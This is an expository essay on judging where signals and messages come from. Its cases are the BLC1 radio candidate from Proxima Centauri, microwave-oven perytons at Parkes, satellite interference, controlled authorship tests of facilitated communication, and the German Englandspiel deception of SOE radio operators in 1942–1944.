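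The team observed Proxima again on three days in November 2020, and for 12 hours a day over five days in 2021, and found nothing. This is weak evidence about the source, because an alien transmitter and a faulty device on Earth can both stop transmitting. Laser light from Proxima would have been stronger evidence of a civilisation there, but *A Search for Optical Laser Emission from Proxima Centauri* (2021) reports none in 29 spectra taken between March and July 2019. This doesn't rule out an alien radio signal, because a civilisation could use radio without pointing lasers at us.

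After all these checks, the team still could not explain BLC1. Elimination alone would have left Proxima Centauri as the source.

### The search for look-alikes

A device that interferes at one frequency often interferes at others. The telescope's receiver covered about 700 to 4,000 MHz, so the team searched the same hours of data for signals resembling BLC1 elsewhere in the band. They found 111 that were present at the same time as BLC1 and drifted in proportion to their frequency. The software had already rejected all of them because they also appeared when the telescope pointed away from Proxima.

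The team then examined each match over the whole observing session. In 36 of the 111, the drift flattened over several hours as BLC1's did. A second search, for signals drifting downwards, gave 310 matches, of which 27 were mirror images of BLC1. All 63 look-alikes were certainly interference, because the telescope had detected them while it was pointing away from Proxima Centauri.

People can disagree about whether signals look alike, so the team looked for a mechanism that would connect them. When two radio signals pass through the same imperfect electronic component, they can create others at the sums and differences of their frequencies, called intermodulation products. If a steady 1,400 MHz signal mixes with the signal from an electronic clock whose frequency is slowly rising, the sum will drift up and the difference will drift down by the same amount, which would explain the mirror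 images.

The team tested this on three groups of look-alikes in which the direction of drift reversed partway along the band. They predicted a strong, steady signal at each reversal. They found two of these signals, at 1,400 and 1,200 MHz, within a few hertz of the predicted frequencies. At the third reversal, near 1,332 MHz, they found only an extremely faint signal. The team suggests that another clock had shifted that group, which is possible but was not part of the prediction.

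BLC1 was not in any of those groups, but it was linked to a clock running at 2.000004 MHz, a rate the team had identified from the spacing of other look-alikes. Three more look-alikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 MHz, differ from BLC1 in frequency by 135, 63 and 40 times that rate, to within about 100 Hz. A frequency chosen at random would fall that close to a multiple about once in 10,000 tries. The same clock connects the three to one another, so they may count as only one match. Even then, by a rough estimate, the chance that any of the 36 upward-drifting look-alikes would line up with BLC1 by luck is under half of one per cent, though this makes no allowance for other spacings the team may have tried.

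Records from other days supported the same conclusion. The team searched the other Proxima observations and some 7,000 from the archive, and found five fainter signals near 982 MHz that resembled BLC1, one of them from four days earlier. At least three also appeared when the telescope pointed away from its target. The companion signals at 712 and 856 MHz appeared with four of the five, and were almost entirely absent from about a month of observations without a BLC1-like signal.

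Sheikh and colleagues concluded that BLC1 was an intermodulation product of local interference whose strength happened to rise and fall in step with the pointing schedule. This match is less surprising than it seems because the software selected for it. If each of 64 related signals independently had a 2% chance of being too faint to see in any reference observation, the chance that at least one would pass the test would be 73%. The 2% is invented, and signals from the same devices would not vary independently. Astronomers already knew that interference could in principle match a pointing schedule, but BLC1 was the first observed case.

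The team never found the devices responsible, but one can have good reason to accept a kind of explanation without knowing the details, as with Soal's score sheets before Markwick examined them. The evidence here is more specific because it connects BLC1 to particular signals that certainly came from Earth. If the receiver had covered only the frequencies around 982 MHz, the team would have missed those signals, and BLC1 might still be unexplained.

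### An argument from priors alone

Ten months before that analysis appeared, Siraj and Loeb (2021) rejected an alien origin in *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal*, without examining the signal in detail. They relied on the Copernican principle, the principle that we should not assume we live at a special time or place. Humans have used radio for about 130 years, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old. If that history is typical, a civilisation is detectable by radio for only a tiny fraction of its planet's life, and two neighbouring stars are very unlikely to have such civilisations at once. Siraj and Loeb simulated this with different possible lifetimes and put the probability of such a civilisation around any given Sun-like star at about 1 in 100 million.

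Their figure is based on the median of a very wide distribution, but the prior probability for a single star should be the average, which a few very long-lived civilisations would raise. The model also describes Sun-like stars, whereas Proxima is a red dwarf, although the two main stars in its system, Alpha Centauri, are more like the Sun. Siraj and Loeb themselves allow one exception, if life on Earth and at Alpha Centauri has a common origin.

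Still, a low prior was a good reason for doubt. Suppose a transmitter at Proxima would certainly have produced a signal like BLC1, while interference would get past the first filters in one search out of 1,000. With Siraj and Loeb's prior, the odds are still 100,000 to 1 against aliens. But "rules out" is too strong because, as Hume's critics argued about miracles, strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. If the signal had features that interference would imitate in only one search out of 10 billion, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of aliens.

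The argument also applies equally to a genuine transmission from Alpha Centauri, so it doesn't help identify what BLC1 was. The look-alikes do help, and they should count as evidence even for people who reject the prior. Someone who thought there was a 1 in 10 chance of a transmitter at Proxima would, on the figures above, have given odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of aliens after the first filters. Siraj and Loeb could only dispute her prior, but Sheikh and colleagues could show her the same pattern in signals from Earth.

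Neither argument shows that Proxima has no inhabitants. Smith and colleagues say that a search of one star over a limited range of frequencies can't establish that.

### Microwave ovens at Parkes

The same telescope had already recorded other strange signals with an ordinary cause. For years it had occasionally picked up bursts, which astronomers called perytons, that lasted about a quarter of a second and whose higher frequencies arrived before the lower ones. Thin gas in space delays radio waves from distant objects in nearly the same way, so the perytons cast doubt on the first fast radio burst, a much shorter pulse recorded in 2001 that seemed to come from far outside our galaxy.

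Astronomers suspected a human cause because perytons came during office hours and mostly on weekdays. The source was unknown until Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, traced them to microwave ovens. A new interference monitor had recorded emission between 2.3 and 2.5 GHz at the times of three perytons in January 2015. Microwave ovens emit in that range, so the team tested the ones on site by heating mugs of water.

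The first session produced one peryton, apparently from the oven in the telescope tower, but someone had been using the staff kitchen's oven at the same time. The second session produced none. On 17 March the team stopped the ovens by opening the door before the timer had finished. The kitchen oven produced three perytons at exactly the moments when the door opened, and the visitors' centre oven produced six in similar tests. Opening the door early produced a peryton about half the time.

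The team could produce the signal themselves, which is better evidence than anyone has for the source of BLC1. Finding out exactly how the imitation signal arose also made it easier to recognise that the 2001 burst was probably real. At the time of that burst, the dish blocked the line of sight to the kitchen, and the visitors' centre was closed because it was 5:50 in the morning.

Ovens have not fully explained the perytons. Sixteen of the 46 known perytons occurred within seven minutes in 1998, many of them 22 seconds apart, which matches the kitchen oven's power cycle. The team could not reproduce this pattern with the oven door closed, and guessed that a piece of foil had been caught in the door. *Piggyback search for fast radio bursts* (2019) describes a peryton at the Nanshan telescope in China whose pulses were narrower and more regular, and which probably did not come from an oven.

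### The problem of unconceived alternatives

The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted the evidence they had and were accepted later. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. It gives a historical reason to take seriously the catch-all, the possibility that the right explanation is not on the list.

In *Confidence of Life Detection*, Vickers, Cowie and colleagues apply this to claims about extraterrestrial life. In the 1950s, the astronomer William Sinton saw features in the spectrum of Mars that he thought made plant life there "extremely likely". The features came from deuterium in Earth's atmosphere. In 1996, other researchers argued that only past microbes could explain a whole set of features in a Martian meteorite, but later work gradually found non-biological explanations.

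Vickers and colleagues distinguish between ruling out every known non-biological source of a possible sign of life and having searched thoroughly for unknown ones. They criticise a seven-level scale for reporting possible detections, whose fourth level requires scientists to show that all known non-biological sources are implausible. Reaching that level should make us very confident if many teams have searched for alternatives for decades, but it means almost nothing if the search has barely started. They think most research on possible signs of life is closer to the early stage, and recommend that astrobiologists describe their uncertainty as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. In partial defence of the scale, its sixth level, as *Life on the Edge* (2025) reproduces it, requires later observations that rule out alternatives proposed after the announcement, which at least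 gives critics time to think of some.

*Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) turns the problem into a threshold. Suppose that no known natural or human process can explain a signal, and that a scientist wants odds of at least K to 1 before announcing aliens. The probability that an unknown process of that kind is responsible must then be less than

1 / (1 + K)

For odds of 10 to 1, that is about 9%. It isn't obvious how anyone could show that the probability is so low.

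Kipping asks what happens if scientists admit that they have no idea how common imitations are. Let f be the fraction of planets where life produces the sign they are looking for, and C the probability that something else produces it on any given planet. The probability of a positive result on one planet is

1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

If 30% of planets give positive results, life could account for all of those results or none, and a larger survey will not by itself show which. Kipping calculates that a survey would need at least about 10,000 planets before it could provide strong evidence of life, and far more under some assumptions. The space telescope that American astronomers are planning for this purpose would examine about 25 planets.

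His remedy is to divide the planets into two groups, one where life should be more common and one where it should be rarer, with imitations equally likely in both. A higher rate of positive results in the first group would then be evidence of life, even without a list of the possible imitations. With 24 planets, about 24% of the possible outcomes would provide strong evidence, and with 76 or more, at least half would.

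This is a good reply to the pessimistic reading of Stanford's argument, and pointing a telescope alternately at and away from a star works on the same principle. It removes any interference that stays constant in every direction, including kinds that nobody has imagined. Scientists don't have to list every possible source, but they do have to assume that imitations are equally likely in both groups or both directions. BLC1 passed this test because that assumption failed. The search for look-alike signals then showed that it was interference, without anyone having to identify the device that produced it. Sheikh and colleagues also recommend observing with two distant telescopes at once. Parkes and the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa could both watch Proxima for about four and a half hours at a time, and local interference, such as that from an oven in the Parkes kitchen, would not appear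 at both.

None of these tests eliminates the chance that the source is something nobody has considered, but they don't have to. According to Vickers and colleagues, Stanford himself accepts that scientists are often right to think they have exhausted the plausible explanations.

### Satellites and false candidates

Satellites make it harder to rule out the remaining possible sources, because they transmit from the sky and their signals can be narrow and drift in frequency. In *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures*, Prabu, DeBoer and colleagues (2026) used public orbital records to estimate how much of a telescope's view satellites occupy. For a telescope like the Murchison Widefield Array in Western Australia, the share roughly doubled between 2008 and 2025. They treat any direction with a satellite in it as unusable for an unambiguous search, which is cautious because some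 satellites won't transmit at the frequency of interest. However, their count also leaves out classified satellites.

They then examined 9,594 night-time observations from that array, about 330 hours of data from 2014 to 2024, and measured the share of each that standard software had discarded as interference. That share rose in seven of the 14 combinations of frequency band and antenna layout they compared, and showed no clear trend in the other seven. All seven increases come from the two layouts in use since 2016, and only one of those layouts shows an increase in every band, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The software also can't separate satellite interference from interference produced on the ground. Prabu and colleagues attribute the rise to satellites because they don't expect ground interference to have grown much at such a remote site.

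Faint emission from many satellites also adds noise, which hides weaker signals. If T is the telescope's normal noise temperature and ΔT is what satellites add, the fraction of searchable space lost is

1 − (T / (T + ΔT))^(3/2)

If the normal temperature were, for illustration, 100 kelvin, an extra 10 kelvin would reduce the volume by about 13%. Astronomers lose more by avoiding frequencies that they know satellites use, since they will never find a signal there.

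If twice as many satellites produce twice as many false candidates, the evidence each new candidate provides for aliens is half as strong. This change is small compared with the disagreement over priors, but it makes independent checks more valuable. Prabu and colleagues suggest pointing telescopes nearly straight up where possible, because fewer satellites usually cross that part of the sky, and using receivers so far apart that different satellites pass over each. They also recommend observing from the far side of the Moon, which is shielded from the Earth's transmitters, though future lunar spacecraft could cause interference there too.

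## Who writes the messages in facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person points to letters or types. The Australian teacher Rosemary Crossley devised the technique for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that impair communication. People who had never said a word seemed to type sentences and even long reports. In the 1990s, controlled tests indicated that most of the words came from the facilitators, who usually didn't realise it.

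According to *Perspective*, an article that defends the practice, a helper may steady the hand, wrist, forearm or elbow, touch the shoulder or back, or sit nearby. The aim is to withdraw physical support as the person becomes more skilled. In two newer versions, the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds up a letterboard and gives spoken prompts or gestures instead.

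A typed message has two possible authors: the disabled person, who is the claimed sender, and the helper. A helper who made up messages on purpose would be an impostor, but one who steers the typing without noticing is a mundane mechanism, because nobody intends to deceive. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, in *Clever Hands* (2003), think it unlikely that the hundreds of helpers who credit their clients with the messages are lying. They compare these helpers to Wilhelm von Osten, who in 1904 exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Von Osten leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when Hans had tapped the right number. He denied influencing the horse even after hearing how he did it.

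The content of a message rarely shows who wrote it. Suppose a message typed with a young man's hand says that he misses his grandmother, who moved away in May. He knows about the move, but so does the helper who sees him every day. Each would be about equally likely to write this, so the message doesn't show which of them did.

### A test with two pictures

Soon after Crossley presented the technique at a Stockholm conference in 1990, an American prosecutor asked Howard Shane to find out who had written the typed messages in a sexual abuse case. Shane had founded a clinic at Boston Children's Hospital for people with little or no speech. In MS NOW's *Netflix’s hit documentary ‘Tell Them You Love Me’ highlights a misleading promise*, he says he tested the helper and the disabled person so that neither knew what the other had been shown. He concluded that the helper had written every answer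 and was responsible for the false allegations. He says he also found that the helper was the author in many later cases.

In the simplest version, the participant sees a picture of a cup while the helper sees a dog, and neither can see the other's picture. The examiner asks the participant to type the name of what he sees. If the typed answer is "cup", it must have come from the participant, unless the helper made a lucky guess or found out some other way. If it is "dog", it came from the helper. An unreadable answer provides little evidence about the source.

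Showing the helper a different picture from the client's makes the test more informative than blindfolding her. If the client types nonsense while she is blindfolded, he may be unable to write, or he may have been nervous that day. But if the typed word is "dog" and only the helper saw a dog, that is evidence that the word came from her.

### The O.D. Heck study

The best-known test took place at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York. Douglas Wheeler, John Jacobson, Raymond Paglieri and Allen Schwartz expected it to show that the technique worked, and published the results in 1993 as *An experimental assessment of facilitated communication*. According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website run by critics of the technique, three staff members had learned it through Syracuse University and taught it to colleagues, and by the time of the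 study 25 people with autism at the centre were typing with help.

The researchers chose the 12 most competent of them, along with nine helpers who firmly believed in the technique. All 12 had reliably typed at least single words with help, and nine reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The helpers told the participants that the purpose was to show others that the communication was real, and all 12 typed their agreement. Because they gave that agreement through the technique being tested, the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee.

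The participants had to name or describe pictures of familiar objects under three conditions:

- They typed with help, and only the participant saw the picture.
- They typed without physical help, though the helper could encourage them aloud.
- They typed with help while both people looked at pictures, which were sometimes the same and sometimes different.

Judges unfamiliar with the technique scored 180 trials and found no clearly correct answer for the participant's picture. That total presumably excludes trials with matching pictures, because a helper who typed the name of her own picture would also have named the participant's. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for pictures that only the helper had seen, according to the study's abstract. Other answers were unintelligible, or were correctly spelled words unrelated to the participant's picture. The researchers called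 the result uncontestable proof of "facilitator control", and the helpers were devastated.

"Uncontestable" is a strong word for a result from 12 people at one institution, but other studies found much the same. *Abstracts* also summarises a 1993 study by Eberlin and colleagues, who tested 21 people with autism before and after 20 hours of training in the technique. Some helpers reported new abilities during the training, but no participant showed unexpected literacy when the helpers could not see or hear the questions. *Controlled Studies*, a list on the critics' website, includes another test in which none of 11 participants communicated independently.

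One study had a slightly different outcome. Students typed about what they had just been doing, which their helpers knew only some of the time. According to an abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, all four helpers guided their students heavily, but one of the seven students passed on two trials. Two trials are too few to show much about him, but they are a reason not to assume that every user would always fail.

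### How a helper can write without noticing

For years, a natural objection to the test results was that someone could hardly type whole sentences without knowing it. Burgess and colleagues addressed this objection in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998). An ideomotor response is a movement that comes from thinking about an action without meaning to perform it, and it is also a common explanation of the Ouija board.

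The researchers used a commercial training video to teach the technique to 40 college students. Each student then helped a woman to type. The students believed that she had a developmental disability and could not speak, but she was working for the experimenters. All 40 credited her with at least part of what they typed, and most credited her with all of it. Yet 89% produced answers that matched information the experimenters had given them, most of which the woman didn't know. Students who responded more strongly in a pendulum test, a standard way to show ideomotor movement, tended to produce more of these answers. Learning about the controversy over the technique made no difference.

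Wegner and colleagues separated two steps, producing an answer and crediting it to somebody else. To study the first step, they asked 64 Harvard students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Random answers would have been right about half the time, but the students were right on 82% of easy questions, such as whether a triangle has three sides, and on 54% of hard ones. In a second experiment, with 60 students, offering a $50 prize for the most random answers made no measurable difference to accuracy. The students who could win the prize believed they had been right 52% of the time, but they had actually been right 64% of the time.

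In the second step, 19 students at the University of Virginia each rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no". A partner laid two fingers on top of theirs. The student heard questions through headphones and tried to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner, who again worked for the experimenters, heard only question numbers and a prompt to answer, so she could not know what to press. The students still answered 87% of the easy questions correctly. On average they gave the partner 36% of the credit, and every student gave her some.

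The students' accuracy is less surprising than the credit they gave the partner. Anyone asked how another student would answer "Are there 15 months in a year?" would sensibly guess "no", so a correct answer doesn't show that the students lost control of their fingers. The researchers partly dealt with this in a fourth experiment by telling some students that the partner would hear the questions only subliminally, and those students were about as accurate as the rest. In the same experiment, some students watched a film that made the technique look effective, while others watched a thorough debunking. Those who saw the favourable film gave the partner 41% of the credit, compared with 24% in the other group, and were more inclined to say they had felt her finger move just before they responded.

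Physical contact was not necessary. In a fifth experiment, students who only tried to empathise with a partner sitting nearby got 94% of the easy questions right and still gave her 32% of the credit for the answers. This is somewhat relevant to letterboard methods, in which the helper need not touch the speller.

These experiments show that a sincere helper's testimony is poor evidence of who wrote a message, because helpers can feel that the other person is contributing when she is not. They don't show that disabled people contribute nothing, since the experimenters had arranged beforehand that the partner would contribute no answers. Burgess's result is closer to the real practice than Wegner's, whose students pressed two keys instead of composing sentences and mostly kept the larger share of the credit for themselves.

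### Anxiety and word-finding

Defenders say that formal tests make people anxious, which makes them do badly. Some also argue that autistic people have trouble finding words, especially under pressure, so asking them to name a picture is unfair. Either could be true of a particular participant. The O.D. Heck helpers tried to reduce the strain by letting participants get used to the room and table beforehand, keeping sessions short and stopping for breaks, but this may not have been enough.

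Anxiety and word-finding trouble should produce blanks, garbled words and wrong words, but they don't explain why the wrong word would name the helper's picture. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a test has 50 pictures and that a nervous participant who can't find the right word names one of the objects at random. She will name the helper's picture about one time in 50. If a helper who is steering produces that name half the time, one such answer favours the helper as the author by 25 to 1, and two favour the helper by 625 to 1. Unreadable answers don't help much in identifying the author, since nerves explain them about as well as steering does.

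An anxious participant may well rely on the helper more than usual and pick up her cues, as a defender could reply. But a defender who argues this concedes that the helper can supply the words, and still has to explain how anyone could tell when she isn't doing so.

### Favourable evidence

In 1996, Donald Cardinal and colleagues reported that some students had typed, with help, words they were shown while their helpers were out of the room. The researchers suggested that practice with the procedure had mattered, which would explain why people failed in briefer tests. Luck is a poor explanation for repeated correct answers, because blind guesses from a long list of words rarely succeed. A more plausible alternative is that the helpers learned the words, for example from somebody in the room who had seen them. Another team could test this by repeating the study with nobody present who knew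 the answers.

Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi write that successive reviews found no empirical support for the claim that the messages come from the client. Even Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, accept that most, but not all, controlled studies failed to confirm the participants' authorship. They studied a single case using accelerometers, which measure movement. This helps show who moves the arm, but someone can move his own arm towards a letter that another person has prompted him to choose.

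The most discussed recent evidence is a 2020 eye-tracking study of letterboard users by the psychologist Vikram Jaswal and colleagues. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, also from the critics' website, summarises it. Nine autistic people who could not speak wore eye-trackers while spelling on a board that a helper held. They pointed to about one letter a second and looked at most letters about half a second before pointing to them. Jaswal says this shows that they were spelling their own thoughts.

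The study counts against one version of the sceptical explanation, in which the helper moves a board under the finger of someone who isn't paying attention. At one letter a second, there is also little time to wait for a cue, notice it and point. But a person who had picked up a cue, or had learned a sequence of prompts, would also look at a letter before pointing to it. The half-second delay between looking and pointing shows that the letter was chosen before the person pointed, but it doesn't identify who chose it. To find that out, the experimenters would have had to control what the helper knew.

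Another study, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions*, compared writing styles and reports that texts typed with physical help generally carry two linguistic imprints, the user's and the helper's. It calls the process co-creation and cautions that the method can't identify which of the two produced any given sentence. A user's distinct style could also come from the helper, who may unconsciously write in the voice she imagines for each client, much as a novelist gives characters different voices. A test with two pictures would be less vulnerable to this, because imagining a user's voice doesn't tell the helper which picture he can see.

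### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Most of the controlled tests concern the older technique, in which the helper touches the person. There is hardly any direct evidence either way about who writes the messages in the letterboard methods. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues looked for tests of this in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, which is due to appear in an autism journal. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, they found 5,856 studies that mention the Rapid Prompting Method or its variants, but none tested authorship adequately by their criteria.

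Jaswal objects that the criteria were too narrow because they excluded eye-tracking and analyses of movement and style. Excluding them seems reasonable in a review of authorship, since none of them by itself controls what the helper knows. But the review found no studies that met its criteria, which means that nobody has adequately tested letterboard methods, not that users were tested and failed.

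In 2018, a journal nearly published a blinded study of a single user and his mother, who was also his helper. The journal withdrew the study after she revoked her consent because she believed it had compromised her identity. The abstract, still on a preprint server, reports no evidence of authentic communication.

Professional bodies remain opposed to these methods. In a letter to Vermont legislators, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA, 2026) wrote that it does not recommend the Rapid Prompting Method. It stressed that its concern is who writes the message, and that it does not object to spelling or letterboards. In May, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities readopted its statement, *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method* (AAIDD, 2026). The National Autism Center (2026) took a similar position to ASHA's in June, and also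 says that supporters have produced no evidence of independent communication from blinded studies. That claim is too sweeping unless the Cardinal result can be explained away.

Supporters have still gained political influence. According to PhillyVoice's *MAHA's treatments for autism* (2026), the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed two autistic people who use assisted spelling to a federal autism panel. One of them, Elizabeth Bonker, wants the government to support training in assisted spelling. In 2023, the Autism National Committee, an advocacy group, called these methods "accepted and valid" in its *Right to Communicate for People with Limited or No Speech*.

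Some supporters consider further tests unethical. Jaswal and his co-authors wrote in January 2026 that more tests "are not what we have in mind". Making people keep proving that their words are their own does seem unkind, but not testing can also harm them, because schools, doctors and courts may act on words that somebody else wrote. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited their commentary, thinks the technique may benefit some autistic people, and that testing a large enough group, with this and other methods, could help identify them.

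### The claims of The Telepathy Tapes

The podcast *The Telepathy Tapes*, which the filmmaker Ky Dickens launched in autumn 2024, claims that some autistic people who spell with help can read minds. Jezebel's *Autistic People Aren’t Monsters Or Magical* reports at least 15 million downloads by May 2025. In January 2025 the Association for Science in Autism Treatment recommended a critical article by Stuart Vyse, and its letter calls the spelling methods pseudoscientific (ASAT, 2025). Schlosser, Shane and others presented an appraisal of the podcast at ASHA's conference in November 2025 (*ASHA 2025*).

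Suppose a mother holds the board while her son correctly spells a number that she can see and he can't. We would expect this if she were cueing him, though it also looks like telepathy. Wheeler and colleagues found the same pattern when the typing named the helper's picture. *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*, a post about a 1997 study of touch by Emiko Kezuka, makes this connection. Unlike the card guesses credited to Gloria Stewart, the spelling can be correct without telepathy or fraud.

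Telepathy also fits the O.D. Heck results poorly. When the participant and the helper saw different pictures and the typed answer named one of them, it was always the helper's. A participant who could read her mind could still see his own picture, so he would have had to name hers instead every time.

An experimenter could distinguish cueing from telepathy by showing the number to someone out of sight and hearing, while a helper who doesn't know the number holds the board. If the son still spelled it correctly, the helper's cues could not be the reason.

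The podcast also relies on families in different places who describe similar experiences. *Unveiling the Hidden World Beneath The Telepathy Tapes, Part I* (Max, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter article, reports that many of these families already knew one another through Facebook groups, churches and retreats, and sometimes shared the same extraordinary stories. If so, their reports are not independent. But even families who had never met could all make the same mistake if each had a parent who knew the answer and held the board.

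### What the test shows about a person's abilities

When the typing names the picture shown to the helper, that answer came from the helper's knowledge. The result doesn't directly establish who wrote any other message, but it shows that this helper can supply words without knowing it, even when she is trying to prove that she doesn't. Other messages typed with her help therefore need independent support before anyone relies on them. Similarly, a man who passes the test by typing "cup" has written that word, but his helper might still be responsible for most of a long letter about his childhood.

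A failed test also does not measure how much the person understands. The O.D. Heck participants could not name the pictures when typing on their own either, which is evidence about their typing, but someone may recognise a cup or follow a conversation without being able to spell. Professionals can assess understanding in other ways, and ASHA recommends teaching people to use signs, pictures, speech-generating devices or letterboards that they control themselves.

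The tests also can't rule out that a small minority of users write their own messages. The O.D. Heck study, the Eberlin study and the further test of 11 people had 44 participants in total, and none passed. If 5% of users could write their own messages and the tests always detected it, there would still be about a 10% chance that nobody in a random group of 44 passed. The chance of missing a capable minority was probably somewhat lower, because the O.D. Heck researchers picked the most competent typists they could find. Some of the minority Amaral hopes for may go on to type with nobody touching them, holding the board or prompting them, and a helper's unnoticed cues would then no longer be a rival explanation for what they write.

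## Captured radio operators in the Netherlands, 1942–1944

A facilitator can unknowingly supply the words that another person's hand types. During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence did something similar on purpose with the radios of captured Dutch agents. The agents worked for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British organisation that supported sabotage and resistance in occupied countries. From March 1942 the Germans used the agents' radios and codes to ask London for more men and weapons, and SOE parachuted them into German hands. The Germans called this Operation North Pole, and historians also call it the Englandspiel, or "England game".

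SOE guarded against this kind of deception by agreeing on a security check with each operator before he left. The check was a deliberate mistake or other mark in his messages. This was a form of authentication, which means checking a sender by something that only the true sender should know or be able to do. An impostor would not know the mark, and a captured operator could warn London by leaving it out.

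### The first message under German control

SOE parachuted Hubert Lauwers, a wireless operator, and Thijs Taconis, a saboteur, into the Netherlands in November 1941. The Germans arrested Lauwers in early March 1942 after an informer betrayed him. Time's *Operation North Pole*, a review of a memoir by the German officer Hermann Giskes, describes what followed. On 15 March, Lauwers sent a German-approved message from a police headquarters near The Hague. The Germans were ready to jam the signal if he departed from the text. But SOE had told him to garble every 16th letter, so sending the text without errors was a warning that he had been caught.

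London replied, and three days later it ordered the agents to prepare for an important drop. On the night of 27 March, a British bomber dropped four containers and another agent over a triangle of lights that the Germans had laid out.

Giskes also supplied evidence that could reach London without the radios. He planted newspaper stories about invented sabotage, blew up a barge full of junk in Rotterdam, and let some shot-down British airmen escape through Spain with German agents secretly escorting them. The same organisation was behind both the messages and the evidence for them, but to London the evidence must have looked like independent confirmation.

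### Missing checks and the operator's touch

The system of checks could work. In February 1942 the Germans captured Willem van der Reyden, a Dutch agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, he left his check out of a message he sent on German orders, and MI6 broke off contact. CIA notes comparing the German accounts of the case record that Joseph Schreieder, the security police officer who worked with Giskes, described a failed attempt to get an answer from London, while Giskes wrote only that he had heard of the arrest.

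SOE received messages from several operators without their security checks and carried on. The Independent reports that SOE radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks." This suggests that SOE thought he was free but careless.

An operator could have left out his security checks by mistake, since tired and frightened people forget things. To use invented numbers, suppose that 5% of free operators habitually forget their checks, that 80% of captured ones leave them out, and that London initially sees a 5% chance that the Germans have caught a particular operator. Missing checks are then 16 times as likely from a captured operator as from a free one, which raises the probability of capture to about 46%. He would still be more likely free than captured, but the risk would be too high to justify dropping another agent to him.

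Further omissions by the same man would add little evidence, because a forgetful operator would keep forgetting. Omissions by other operators should have counted for more, unless they had a common innocent cause, such as poor training, which Dutch trainees had complained about.

The reminder also damaged the check by revealing to the Germans that a mark was missing. They could now try to force the operator to disclose it, so if the mark then appeared, it would give London little reassurance.

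Another possible test was the operator's style of Morse. The Spectator's *Counter-Espionage* (1953) says that a trained operator could recognise a regular correspondent's touch as surely as most people recognise a BBC announcer, and that wartime services relied on this constantly. Yet Giskes replaced captured operators with Germans, apparently without arousing suspicion. Six men eventually worked fourteen radio links.

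Listeners can recognise an operator's touch only if they have heard it before. If the Germans arrested an agent as he landed and used their own operator from the start, London's listeners may have had no genuine transmissions from the field for comparison. They could still have noticed that several supposedly separate agents had the same touch. The search for look-alikes of the Proxima signal similarly identified a common source from the resemblance between signals.

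### How the deception ended

The Royal Air Force noticed that its aircraft reached the Netherlands without opposition and then suffered heavy losses on the way home. It stopped flying these missions after May 1943. That autumn two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, escaped from prison and reached Switzerland, where they reported that the Germans controlled the operation.

Giskes used the radio links to discredit the men who could expose them. Before the men reached London, he sent a message that appeared to come from another agent and accused them of working for Germany. The Spectator (1998) recounts that the British detained them as suspected Gestapo agents.

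Their warning still seems to have had some effect. Time reports that London's messages became uniformly dull after the escape. On 1 April 1944, Giskes sent a final message regretting that SOE was trying to do business in the Netherlands without him and promising its future visitors the usual reception.

Sources differ on how many agents were captured and killed. The New York Times (1946) reported that the Germans had seized forty agents. Time later reported 54 captured and 47 executed, and other counts put the dead at about fifty. Giskes had obtained a written guarantee from Himmler's security headquarters that the prisoners would live, but the SS sent most of them to the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944 and killed them there.

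### Messages without mistakes

Leo Marks, SOE's young head of codes, became suspicious for a different reason. Agents had to encode messages quickly while the Germans tried to locate their transmitters, and their mistakes sometimes made a message impossible for London to decode. Asking for a repeat exposed the agent to more danger. According to Engineering News' *Operation North Pole II* (2018), Marks therefore set up an office of women to work out what had gone wrong. They received a steady supply of indecipherable messages from other countries, but none from the Netherlands.

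In *Leo Marks head of SOE Codes and Cyphers*, Malcher quotes Marks as saying that no message London received from the Netherlands had ever been indecipherable because of a coding mistake. Marks inferred that experts were encoding the traffic in safety. SOE's Dutch section rejected his concern.

His inference can be written as a likelihood ratio. Let f be the probability that a free agent makes a message indecipherable, and g the corresponding probability for a German expert. If mistakes occur independently, the evidence from n messages without a failure is

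P(no failures | German control) / P(no failures | free agents) = ((1 − g) / (1 − f))ⁿ

Suppose free agents spoil 5% of their messages (f), agents under German control spoil 0.1% (g), and London has received 100 messages. The probability that none are spoiled is about 0.905 under German control and 0.006 for free agents, a ratio of about 150 to 1. If f is only 1%, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1. The inference therefore depends on how often free agents spoiled messages, which Marks could estimate from the other countries.

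The perfect messages and the missing security checks are much harder to explain innocently together than separately. The Dutch agents may have sent perfect messages because they were more careful. If there is a 10% chance that they were as accurate as the German experts, perfect messages alone cannot raise the likelihood ratio for German control above 10 to 1, however many arrive. But SOE was already excusing the missing checks by supposing that the agents were careless, and agents who repeatedly forgot a simple agreed mark would probably have spoiled some messages too.

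Errors are evidence of authenticity only while an impostor doesn't know that anyone is counting them. The Germans could easily have added some mistakes. This makes the test less durable than a secret check, but no prisoner could reveal it under interrogation, because nobody had agreed on it beforehand.

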